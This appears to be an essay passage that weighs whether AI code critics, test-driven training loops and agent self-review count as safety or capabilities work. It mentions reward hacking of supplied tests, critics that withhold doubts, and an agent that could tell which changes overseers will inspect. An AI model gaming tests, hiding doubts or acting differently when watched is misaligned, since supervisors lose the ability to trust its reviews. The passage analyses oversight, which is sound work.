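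For code, hidden tests could replace the human judge of quality. Suppose a model reviews 100 of its own faulty programs. It scores 80 as suspicious, but its critiques identify a real fault in only 50. If its scores are not just as high for correct programs, there are up to 30 cases in which a supervisor would want to hear "something seems wrong here, but I can't say what". A company that tunes its commercial reviewer for precision, as OpenAI does, has a reason to leave such comments out. Training a critic to disclose its doubts therefore mainly helps the supervisor, whereas training it to detect more faults also improves the product.

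### Three cases

Companies would very likely build loops driven by supplied tests anyway, since these loops improve their products and they already use them. Circularity is a minor problem because the feedback comes from running the program. The loops give users fewer accidental bugs, which is a safety benefit, but they leave room for reward hacking and for faults the tests don't cover. Making them more efficient is therefore mainly capabilities research. Developing tests that are harder to exploit is more plausibly safety research, although it also improves the product.

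Critics that assist human reviewers have the strongest claim to advancing safety. A person can confirm a reported bug without trusting the critic, which is how the plan of Saunders and colleagues avoids the circularity of trusting a model to check a model's output. But this protection covers only the bugs the critic reports. If reviewers start to approve whatever it passes, a company may merge code faster with no better protection than the critic alone provides. The benefit also depends on how many faults the critic detects but does not report.

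Every objection applies to an agent that writes, reviews and merges its own code with no person involved. Its approval is evidence of safety only if one already trusts the agent. As reviewer, the agent has the same misunderstandings it had as author, and self-attribution bias may add to them. The commercial benefit is large and obvious, because the company no longer has to wait for a human reviewer.

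Self-review might still improve the agent's code, but as a safety measure it should be compared with the human check it replaces, rather than with no review. A company could make that comparison by taking a random sample of the changes the agent approved, including ones it was confident about, and using people or hidden tests to check them for faults. This would measure how often the agent misses faults without relying on its own verdicts. For small changes that are easy to reverse, the measured miss rate might justify removing the human reviewer. It would not be enough if one missed change could do serious harm before anyone noticed, or if the agent could tell which changes people were going to inspect.
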